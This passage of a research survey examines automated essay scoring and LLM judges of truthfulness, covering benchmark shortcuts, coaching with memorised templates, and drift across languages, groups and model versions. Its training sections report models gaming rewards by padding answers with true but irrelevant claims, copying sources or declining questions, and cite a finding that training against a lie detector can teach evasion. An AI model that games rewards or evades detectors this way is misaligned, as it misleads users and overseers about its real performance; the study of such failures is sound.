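Sensitivity also depends on how clearly the task specifies what to look for. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 90% of the missing claims, where it had a list to check against, but only 56% of the overstated claims, where it had to compare the wording with the evidence.

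The experiment also showed that padding a sentence can change what it claims, which is a problem for studies of length. Chen and colleagues had planned to include padding among the harmless edits, but early versions added phrases such as "as is well known", which are claims in themselves. After the researchers removed these phrases, the three people still disagreed about whether extra detail changed what a sentence claimed. One usually thought that a more precise description changed the claim, while the other two rarely did. The researchers therefore left out both kinds of edit that lengthened sentences, so the invariance of 0.945 doesn't cover changes in length. Some of the padding in other experiments may also have changed the meaning.

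### Why benchmarks can miss low sensitivity

A judge with low sensitivity can still do well on a benchmark if surface features predict the correct answers. The table shows how accurate Chen and colleagues' surface-only predictors were on four sets of paired answers, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Benchmark | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
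| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The predictors need both answers to do this well. On RewardBench, no particular length marks an answer as good, so a program that is given one answer at a time learns little from that answer's length. Given both answers, it can use the fact that the shorter one is more often correct. A developer who checked for shortcuts one answer at a time could wrongly conclude that the benchmark was sound.

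The shortcuts also differ between benchmarks. Chen and colleagues could train a predictor on one set of labels and test it on another in only two of the possible combinations, and its agreement beyond chance was weak in both (kappas of 0.16 and 0.11). Testing judges on several benchmarks would therefore help to expose any that had learned the quirks of just one.

RM-Bench did best because its designers wrote the answers at three levels of style, so that style would be a poor guide to which answer was right. The same method would work for truthfulness. Developers could write each true and false answer in plain, hedged and confident versions, with and without citations, and check whether the judge's verdicts depended on the facts or the style.

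## Coaching writers and training models to raise the score

Unlike a researcher who pads an essay to test a scorer and then stops, candidates and their coaches keep adjusting, because they learn a little more from each score about what the scorer rewards. Developers put a language model through a similar process when they use a judge's scores as the *reward* in training. The model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

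### Memorised passages in English tests

The most detailed evidence on coaching comes from Pearson, whose English test, PTE Academic, is used to help decide who can live permanently in Australia. In *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Hughes and Clesham (2024) call memorised scripts by far the most common way candidates try to game the test. Since 2009, Pearson's scoring program has given zero to answers that are completely off topic. Coaches responded with templates general enough to seem relevant to almost any question. In 2022, the program began giving zero to answers that relied too heavily on known templates.

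To test the new system, Pearson had two markers decide whether each of 2,000 essays relied on a memorised script. They agreed on 1,530 (76.5%). Among those, the system flagged 16 essays that neither marker had flagged. Hughes and Clesham count none of these as false positives, because a review found large amounts of known template text in all 16. But Pearson was reviewing its own system's apparent mistakes. It also left out the 470 essays on which the markers disagreed, where an undeserved zero was most likely.

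Pearson gives no estimate of how many marks a memorised script adds. One popular script for describing a picture has the candidate list colours and numbers, sometimes ones that aren't in the picture, and Hughes and Clesham say the result doesn't score particularly well. Some coaches also teach candidates to imitate a British accent, speak like a robot or repeat only part of a sentence, because they misunderstand how the program works. Bad advice can spread widely, so a template's popularity is poor evidence that it raises scores.

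In the ETS study *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) tested whether *shell language*, stock phrasing that fits almost any topic, had affected essay scores. They ran a detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays, then had people rescore a selection. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores, although those scores had been somewhat lenient in general.

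This is the best evidence against the worry about coaching, but it concerns the GRE's whole scoring process, including the human raters. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) explain in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* that on the version of the GRE they studied, e-rater was used only to check human scores. A memorised passage could therefore raise e-rater's score without changing the candidate's result.

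E-rater scored essays from mainland China higher than human markers did. *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on the test-preparation website TOEFL Resources, quotes ETS researchers' suggestion that coaching schools might be part of the reason. Memorised text is grammatical and well organised, which e-rater rewards, while a person may notice that it doesn't quite fit the question. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* reports that markers in the 2018 study found shell language widespread in essays from China.

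Ramineni and Williamson also found a difference in method that could let memorised passages through. Human markers seemed to apply rules and conditions, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A marker can give a low mark to an essay that avoids the question, however good the prose, but in a weighted sum the prose can make up for it.

Candidates also memorise passages for tests that people mark. Wray and Pegg (2009), in *The effect of memorized learning on the writing scores of Chinese IELTS test-takers*, developed a way to separate memorised text from a candidate's own language in 233 scripts from IELTS, where human examiners score the writing. Automated scoring is therefore only part of the problem, so adding human scorers can only partly solve it. Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic* announces that people help to score some answers in tests taken after 7 August 2025, and Pearson (2025)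 said the change would help to detect copied or unoriginal answers.

There is strong evidence that many candidates memorise passages, but little evidence that this raises their final scores. The effect could be larger when a program scores essays without a human rater, but none of these studies measured that.

### A reward for supported claims

For language models, researchers can measure what happens when training targets the score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give more factual long answers. They checked the answers with VeriScore, the claim-checking pipeline. The main part of their reward was

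factuality reward = F / (T + 1)

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. The 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims.

An answer with seven supported claims out of ten gets a reward of 7/11, or 0.64. If the model adds ten claims that are true but irrelevant, the reward rises to 17/21, or 0.81. The answer still contains the three unsupported claims, and the reader has learned nothing more about the question.

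Adding a claim that has a probability *p* of being supported changes the expected reward from F/(T + 1) to (F + *p*)/(T + 2), which is an increase whenever *p* is greater than the current reward. For the answer that scored 0.64, a relevant claim with a 60% chance of being right would lower the expected reward, while a well-known fact about something else would raise it. The incentive to change the subject is therefore strongest when the model knows little about what the user asked.

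Chen and colleagues saw this in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and went on to give many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore added two terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The second term rewards detail. In the third, B is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The table shows average results on six benchmarks for different versions of the reward. GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column.

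| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Factuality | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

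The version with the highest share of supported claims produced the least preferred answers. In these answers, Chen and colleagues found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at the first two columns of results would have chosen this version.

Surprisingly, the relevance term largely fixed the problem. In the main model, μ was 0.1, so relevance could add at most 0.1 to the reward, less than the 0.17 added by the padding in the example above. It may have worked because training compares four answers to the same question, so a bonus of 0.1 can decide between answers whose claims are about equally well supported. But when the researchers gave detail a high weight, the preference for the trained model's answers fell below 50% again.

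Chen and colleagues also changed the judges between training and testing. They trained the model with a faster version of VeriScore and used Llama 3.1 8B to judge relevance, then tested it with the original VeriScore and GPT-4o. This makes it less likely that the gains came from one judge's quirks, but both versions of VeriScore credit irrelevant claims, and no person checked the results.

### Five training methods compared

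In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported an independent test of this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. The methods' developers had used different models, data and measures, so their published gains weren't comparable. Amatya and colleagues applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models on four benchmarks. Two, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, consisted of short questions, one asked for biographies, and one contained other requests for factual information.

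None of the methods was significantly better overall than the untrained model. The table shows the results for TruthfulQA and the biographies.

| Method | TruthfulQA answers correct | Claims per biography | Claims supported | Claims supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
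| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Long answers produced two small exceptions. FactGRPO's combined score for precision and recall on biographies was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's once irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims, but only because it cut biographies to about three words.

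FactGRPO's score on TruthfulQA fell, but the result is mixed. After training, the model declined 37% of the questions, up from 11%, so it gave wrong answers to fewer of them (40%, down from 48%). By Lin and colleagues' definition, which counts declining as truthful, it had become more truthful. But it was right less often when it did answer.

In the biographies, the factuality reward could be high even when the claims were irrelevant. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factuality part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1. If the model had stopped after admitting that it didn't know, that part would have been 0 because there would have been no claims to count. This model was trained without the relevance term, but adding the term made no measurable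 difference in the reproduction.

Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. They were at least as common with the other methods that gave long answers, appearing in up to 46% of biographies. The reproduction therefore shows that the reward gives credit for padding that models already produce, but not that it made padding more common. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, which supports the same conclusion because the untrained model's precision also fell, by 7 points on biographies and 13 on the other long answers.

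The real falls were probably smaller, because the automatic filter often removed claims it should have kept. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they also agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim, but with only 55% of its decisions to remove one. They confirmed 97% of VeriScore's decisions to accept a claim. Its main weakness as a reward is therefore that it credits true claims nobody asked for, since it rarely credits unsupported ones.

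KnowRL lengthened answers and FAITH shortened them. KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than the untrained model's, but fewer of them were supported. Biographies from FAITH's model shrank from 274 words to 3. Amatya and colleagues point out that both rewards suit short questions with a known answer and break down on longer tasks. But their measurements suggest that the rewards weren't the main cause of these changes. Both methods begin by training the model to imitate example answers, which were very short in FAITH's case, and most of the change had happened by the end of that stage.

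### When declining raises the score

In a separate test of KnowRL, a reward and a benchmark failed together. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1. This is more than the +1 for declining only when *p* is above two-thirds, so declining earns more on harder questions.

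Amatya and colleagues tested the model that KnowRL's developers had released on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 2.0% for the original model, which matches the improvement its developers had published. But this measure ignores questions that a model declines:

| | Original model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 51 | 465 |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 33 |
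| Accuracy on questions answered | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The score rose even though correct answers fell from nine to two. Still, a user who wants to avoid false answers might prefer the trained model, which gave 33 of them instead of 440. The result is good or bad depending on whether the test is meant to measure knowledge or truthfulness, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two.

The reproduction has its own limits, especially for FactGRPO. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their test of FactGRPO's original set-up, the share of supported claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies, compared with 21 in the published results. They say this result shows what a tenth of the training can do and doesn't refute the method. They also trained each method only once, on a small model,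 so the results might differ with another run or a larger model.

### Copying from the source

Many systems answer questions using passages they have retrieved, such as search results. Developers can reward *faithfulness*, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that this reward favours copying, because the passages nearly always support a sentence taken from them. Sentences that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, wrote in its own words were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

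If the passages support a share *a* of the sentences a model writes itself and a share *c* of those it copies, and it copies a share *k* of its sentences, then

faithfulness = *a* + *k*(*c* − *a*)

Suppose *a* is 0.80 and *c* is 0.95. An answer with half its sentences copied scores 0.875 on average, and one with every sentence copied scores 0.95, even though the model hasn't gotten any better at writing supported sentences.

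Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward, alone and with two common defences. One discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, and the other subtracts marks for copying. The last column shows how often the answers included the short facts that a correct answer should contain.

| Training | Faithfulness | Text copied | Average words | Questions declined | Expected facts included |
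|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a limit on change | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each defence reduced copying but led to another way of scoring well. With the copying penalty, the model declined to answer most questions, and two-thirds of its sentences only repeated information from the question. For example, it replied to a question about a song with "The song was released".

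Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to count a sentence only if the model wrote most of it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Pearson's detector, which checks for a candidate's own words, is based on similar reasoning. In both cases, text taken from elsewhere may be good, but it is weak evidence of what the writer can do.

The new reward worked better on all four models trained with it. The share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46%. People who checked one model's answers to 250 questions found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. But the models also declined fewer questions when the passages didn't contain the answer. A model trained this way might be more faithful to its sources in general but worse at indicating when they lack the answer.

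A judge of honesty can come under the same pressure. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training a model against a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

### A few attempts against thousands

A candidate who takes PTE Academic three times learns very little about the scorer, because results usually take two days and the report gives one score for writing as a whole, not one for each essay. Coaches learn more because they can pool the experience of many candidates. Samant and colleagues found that this was enough for coaches to keep offering new templates after each update to Pearson's detector, but the coaches still had to guess what had changed.

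Training a model involves much less guesswork. Chen and colleagues used the reward to score around 16,000 answers, four for each of about 4,000 questions. VeriScore took less than five seconds per answer, and the training procedure used the scores directly. Training would soon correct a mistaken belief like the one about British accents, because answers based on it wouldn't score higher.

The number of attempts alone doesn't determine how far a model will exploit a reward. Amatya and colleagues' run of FactGRPO involved about 1,600 scored answers, and the average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, the share of copied text nearly doubled by the halfway point. The experiments differed in their models, rewards and training settings, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

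Developers do have one advantage over testing agencies. They can read a model's answers throughout training, while an agency sees only the essays that candidates submit after coaching. Chen and colleagues caught the answer about Leon Wildes in their early experiments and changed the reward before training their final model.

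## Comparisons across writers, languages and model versions

When candidates memorise passages or developers train a model against a judge, the texts that the scorer receives change. The texts can also change without anyone trying to raise a score, for example when a test attracts candidates from new countries or researchers translate a benchmark into another language. Sometimes the scorer itself changes because a company replaces its model with a newer one. Any of these changes can cause drift, since a scorer that works well in one setting may make different mistakes in another.

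### E-rater and human markers, group by group

ETS researchers have compared e-rater's scores with human scores for different groups since at least 1999, when an early version scored Chinese speakers higher than human raters did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) describes a later comparison by gender, ethnicity and country, first published in 2012. The researchers sampled about 3,000 GRE essays that gave an opinion on an issue and another 3,000 that evaluated an argument.

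On the GRE issue essays, e-rater's scores correlated with a human marker's more closely than a second human marker's did, for men, women and every ethnic group. E-rater's average score was also close to the human average for most groups. The main exception was mainland China, where e-rater's average was 3.74 and the human average was 3.29, according to *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014).

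An early version of Ramineni and Williamson's study, which Wendler and Bridgeman also summarise, was much larger, with 1,000 essays written between July 2009 and February 2010 on each of 101 issue questions and 114 argument questions. The table shows the results on the issue questions for eight groups. A positive standardized mean difference (SMD) means e-rater scored the group higher than human raters did.

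| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tested in* | | | | |
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| *Ethnicity* | | | | |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
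| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |

The 0.68 figure for China seems to use a standard deviation that combines the human and machine scores. Dividing by the human standard deviation alone, which was 0.58, would give 0.78. The gap is large either way, but someone who checked only the overall averages would have missed it, because essays from China made up only about 4% of the sample and e-rater met all of ETS's criteria for the sample as a whole.

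The researchers then looked at e-rater's features and found that candidates in China wrote longer essays than average, with more sophisticated vocabulary and more of the parts that the organization feature counts. They also made more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, but length and structure can make up for errors in a weighted sum. According to Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues (2012), in *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment*, the 2012 article reached a similar conclusion about well-organised essays with poor grammar and called the group differences "substantial enough that they should not be ignored".

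The gap probably doesn't come from the Chinese language, because essays from Taiwan showed no comparable gap. It was also smaller on the argument questions, where memorised all-purpose passages are harder to use. Both patterns support the theory that coaching schools are partly responsible, although differences in how schools teach essay writing could also explain them.

On the argument questions, e-rater instead scored some groups lower than human markers did. In the 2012 study, African American candidates averaged about 3.3 from human markers and 3.1 from e-rater. In the larger study, e-rater's scores on these questions for African American candidates and for candidates in Taiwan were low enough for ETS to investigate.

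### Why a gap doesn't show which score is wrong

It is tempting to treat the human scores as correct and the gap as e-rater's error. But the gap combines two errors:

machine score − human score = (machine score − true score) − (human score − true score)

The gap of 0.45 points for China could arise because e-rater alone scored these essays 0.45 too high, because people alone scored them 0.45 too low, or because e-rater was too generous and people too harsh by about half that amount each. Collecting more essays would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't help to choose between these explanations. Yaneva and von Davier, in *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*, point out that any test has the same problem, because nobody can directly observe the true differences between groups.

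Ramineni and Williamson asked whether e-rater, the human markers or both were at fault. In the early version of the study, five expert markers rescored the 403 essays on which e-rater and the original markers had disagreed most. Their comments suggested that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly, gave too much credit for length and sometimes too little for content. But the researchers found that the structure of the scoring scale strongly influenced the human markers.

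This is reasonable evidence that e-rater overrated the essays from China, but it isn't conclusive. Any prejudice the experts shared with the original human markers would have made the original scores look right. Essays with extreme disagreements also include more than their share of cases in which one marker made a mistake, so they may not explain the average gap.

The experts' comments on memorised text show that whether a score is right depends on what it is supposed to measure. According to the 2018 report, as quoted by TOEFL Resources, ETS trains its markers to be neutral towards such text and to look for original ideas beyond it. Some markers thought candidates had used memorised phrases cleverly to structure their essays better. If that is a writing skill, part of e-rater's extra credit was deserved.

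### When language models mark the essays

Language models used as markers have also differed from human markers more for some groups of students than for others. In 2024, two ETS researchers, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, using the same guide as the human markers. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from people. It scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than people did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower.

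One possible reason is that GPT-4o rarely gave high marks. People gave 732 essays a 6, while the model gave a 6 to only three. Asian American students had the highest average from the human markers, 4.3, so avoiding the top of the scale would lower their scores the most. But the gap was about the same for the other three groups instead of rising steadily with their average scores, which makes this explanation less convincing. Example essays showing how people used the scale might have reduced the problem, but GPT-4o was given none.

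More recent evidence concerns people writing in a second language. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on three sets of essays, one from American students in grades 6 to 10 and two from learners of English. When the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the full marking guide, its scores for the American students were on average 0.05 points below the human scores on a six-point scale. For the two sets by English learners, which had five-point scales, its scores averaged 0.83 and 0.34 points below the human scores.

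The model was harsh mostly about correctness. With shorter instructions, it scored the learners' grammar 1.04 points below the human markers, but their cohesion only 0.12 below. Kucia and colleagues suggest that people forgive errors if the message is clear, and adjust their expectations when they know who is writing. The models had no information about the writers and may have judged them by the standard of an idealised native speaker.

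Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writers, because the American students' essays received one overall score, while the learners' essays received separate scores for three or six qualities. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to mark both groups' essays with the same guide.

Even so, ETS's experts thought e-rater was too lenient about language errors, whereas these models penalized those errors more than people did. A group that gains from one generation of scorer could therefore lose from the next. The correlation between essay length and score also varied. Among the American students, it was 0.71 for human scores and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B's, but on one set of essays by English learners it was 0.18 for human scores and 0.33 for the model's.

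Schools also use programs to detect AI-written essays. These programs judge who wrote a text, not whether it is true. According to ETS's *AI-Assisted Writing*, undisclosed AI use is mainly a problem in unsupervised assignments. Findings conflict on whether detectors are biased against non-native writers. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven public detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written, but they made very few such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. Jiang, Hao and colleagues at ETS (2024) trained their own detectors on GRE essays and found almost perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. These results may both be right. Many public detectors relied on how predictable the wording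 was, and non-native writers tend to use more common words, whereas ETS trained its detectors on essays written for the same test. A detector that rarely makes false accusations against one group of students may therefore still make many against another.

### Judging truth in five languages

The best evidence on how truthfulness judges handle a change in the texts they judge comes from translation. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The first three are closely related, while Basque is unrelated to any other living language and has much less text online for models to learn from. In each language, people labelled 400 answers as truthful or not, 100 from each of four models.

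The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of several judges. Like GPT-judge, these judges had been trained on the labelled answers that Lin and colleagues collected, either in English only or with machine translations into the other four languages. The table shows each judge's kappa, which measures its agreement with people beyond chance.

| Judge | Training languages | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
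|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | English | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All five | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All five | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Llama 2 7B agreed well with people in English but only slightly in Basque. Someone who had tested only in English would have preferred it to the Gemma 2 9B judge trained on English, although Gemma was far better in Basque. Switching from Llama to Gemma raised kappa in Basque from 0.20 to 0.48, and using translated training data raised it further to 0.60. The translated data had less effect on a version of Gemma 2 9B without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), raising its kappa in Basque only from 0.46 to 0.50.

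A judge can reach a kappa of 0.60 and still make errors that distort comparisons between languages. The next table compares the share of answers that people called truthful with the share that the best judge called truthful.

| Model tested | English, people | English, judge | Basque, people | Basque, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 73% | 84% | 62% | 73% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 76% | 48% | 52% |
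| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 66% | 34% | 47% |

People found that Llama 3 8B was 33 points less truthful in Basque than in English, but the judge's scores showed a difference of only 19 points. For Llama 3 70B, the judge's scores slightly overstated the difference. People labelled answers to 100 of the questions and the judge assessed all 817, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets explains part of the mismatch. It doesn't easily explain why the judge's score for Llama 3 8B was so close to people's in English but 13 points higher in Basque, because people labelled answers to the same 100 questions in both languages. Chance may also have contributed.

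Calvo Figueras and colleagues also trained judges to assess whether an answer was informative. Models without instruction tuning seemed more truthful in Spanish (51.7%) than in English (46.3%) because they declined to answer more often in Spanish, and TruthfulQA counts declining as truthful. In Spanish, 81.3% of their answers were informative, compared with 94.0% in English.

The best of these judges agreed well with people about a model without instruction tuning (kappa 0.78), but all of the judges agreed very poorly with people about instruction-tuned models, and many identified no uninformative answers at all. The researchers attribute this to how rarely instruction-tuned models give uninformative answers. That rarity makes kappa hard to interpret, since a judge that called every answer informative would usually agree with people but still have a kappa of 0.

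The published percentages suggest that rarity isn't the whole explanation. People called about 113 of the 1,500 answers from instruction-tuned models (7.5%) uninformative, and 101 of the 500 from the other model. The judges therefore had at least as many uninformative answers to find in the first group, but missed most or all of them. These answers may have looked different from the ones in the training data. A newer model might write a long, polite paragraph that never answers the question, and a judge that had learned to recognise "I have no comment" could easily miss it.

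Answers had also become harder for people to judge. The evaluators needed a new rule for long answers, requiring them to check any claim or statistic that went beyond the reference answers. Of the 817 questions, 529 depend on time or place, such as one about what American law forbids people to do to a flag, so some of the answers the judges learned could go out of date.

Translation itself was less of a problem. Replacing the professional translations of the questions with machine translations changed average truthfulness for instruction-tuned models by no more than about two points in any language. But on average, about 100 of the 817 verdicts differed between the two versions, sometimes because a synonym led the model to answer differently. These changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the benchmark's average was much more stable than its results on individual questions.

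### Twelve markers for the same essays

The scorer can change even if the writers and texts stay the same. In testing, a marker's *severity* is its tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the severity of 12 language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The study was preregistered, so its hypotheses and methods were fixed before data collection began.

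The models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, a national examination, three times each. The scale runs from 0 to 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five skills. All but one of the models also scored 1,400 American essays from the Hewlett data. The table shows five of the models' results on the Brazilian essays.

| Model | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
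|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

All 12 models correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient and most severe were 219 points apart. Someone choosing by correlation would see little difference between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a student's average mark would depend heavily on the choice. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite.

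The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody knows who gave them, so they are weak evidence that any one model is too harsh. The 219-point range doesn't depend on them, because it compares the models with one another. Two trained people had marked the American essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale at most. The range across the 11 models was 15 to 33% of the scale. A range across 11 markers is naturally wider than a gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' were still 8 to 15 times larger.

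Severity also seemed to depend on essay quality. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This looks like GPT-4o's reluctance to give top marks, but some of it is a statistical artifact. The essays with the highest human scores include some that a marker happened to overrate, so any other marker would tend to score them lower.

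The American essays allowed a better test, because Sunkavalli could sort them by one human rater's scores and compare the models' scores with the other rater's. The models still marked strong essays more harshly than weak ones on two of the four sets, but they showed no such pattern on the third and the opposite one on the fourth. A developer therefore can't assume that adding the same number of points to every score will correct a model that marks too harshly.

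Scoring an essay several times and averaging the results doesn't solve the problem either. Most of the models were already consistent enough after one attempt, and averaging doesn't correct a model that is consistently harsh.

### New versions of the same marker

Sunkavalli included five pairs of older and newer models. The Llama models belong to different generations, and the others are successive versions from one family. In all five pairs, the two models differed in severity on the Brazilian essays by more than chance would explain. The table's figures for the American essays are calculated from the published averages. A positive number means the newer model gave higher scores.

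| Change | Brazilian essays (points out of 1,000) | American essays (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | no data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −2.0 |

A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would have seen scores on the Brazilian essays fall by 133 points, even if the students wrote just as well. The same change raised scores slightly on the American essays. The two sets differed in language, type of essay and marking guide, so it isn't clear what caused the reversal. The ranking of the models by severity on the American essays also changed when Sunkavalli reworded the instructions. How severely a model marks on one task may therefore be a poor guide to how severely it marks on another.

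The study has no data for Claude Sonnet 4 on the American essays because the provider withdrew access partway through. All 12 models ran on one company's platform, so a shift could also come from the software running a model rather than the model itself.

Some of the study's predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected "silent drift", in which a new version changes the scores while its agreement with people stays the same. But quadratic weighted kappa, the measure of agreement, also changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for the fifth was unclear. An organisation that monitored only agreement could therefore have noticed that something was wrong, but not which way the scores had moved.

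Another prediction was that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of models changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in kappa, and chance could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test would have missed smaller effects, so it doesn't show that severity is harmless when choosing a judge. The models were also less accurate than trained markers on three of the four American sets.

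The study's results are inconclusive on *halo*, the tendency for one general impression to influence the scores for separate qualities. The planned comparison suggested that the models showed more halo than trained people, but the result reversed when Sunkavalli had models and people score the same qualities in the same essays.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found much less change between versions. It tested four successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese language model, on three sets of questions about which of two answers was better. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

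The two studies don't contradict each other. If a new version scores every answer 10% lower, the better answer in each pair still scores higher, so a test that only compares pairs can't detect the shift. The size of the change also matters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the smallest Qwen3 model with one more than twice as large, accuracy on one set rose from 46% to 62%.

### Severity in judges of truth

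For a truthfulness judge, the equivalent of severity is how readily it accepts an answer. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are true. The old judge accepts 95% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones, while its replacement accepts 88% and 5%. The model's score, the share of its answers accepted, falls from 72.5% to 63.1%, although the answers are the same. The judges' accuracy is almost identical, at 90.5% and 90.1%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would probably blame the model for the lower score.

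Differences of this size have occurred between real judges. In the EMBER experiment on hedging, the judges' error rates on GPT-4's plain answers imply scores from 72% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge to 88% with Llama 3 8B, although every judge had a reference answer. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with its successor GPT-4o would have raised GPT-4's score from 74% to 81% and the judge's agreement with people from 87% to 91%. Agreement and severity also changed together in Sunkavalli's study.

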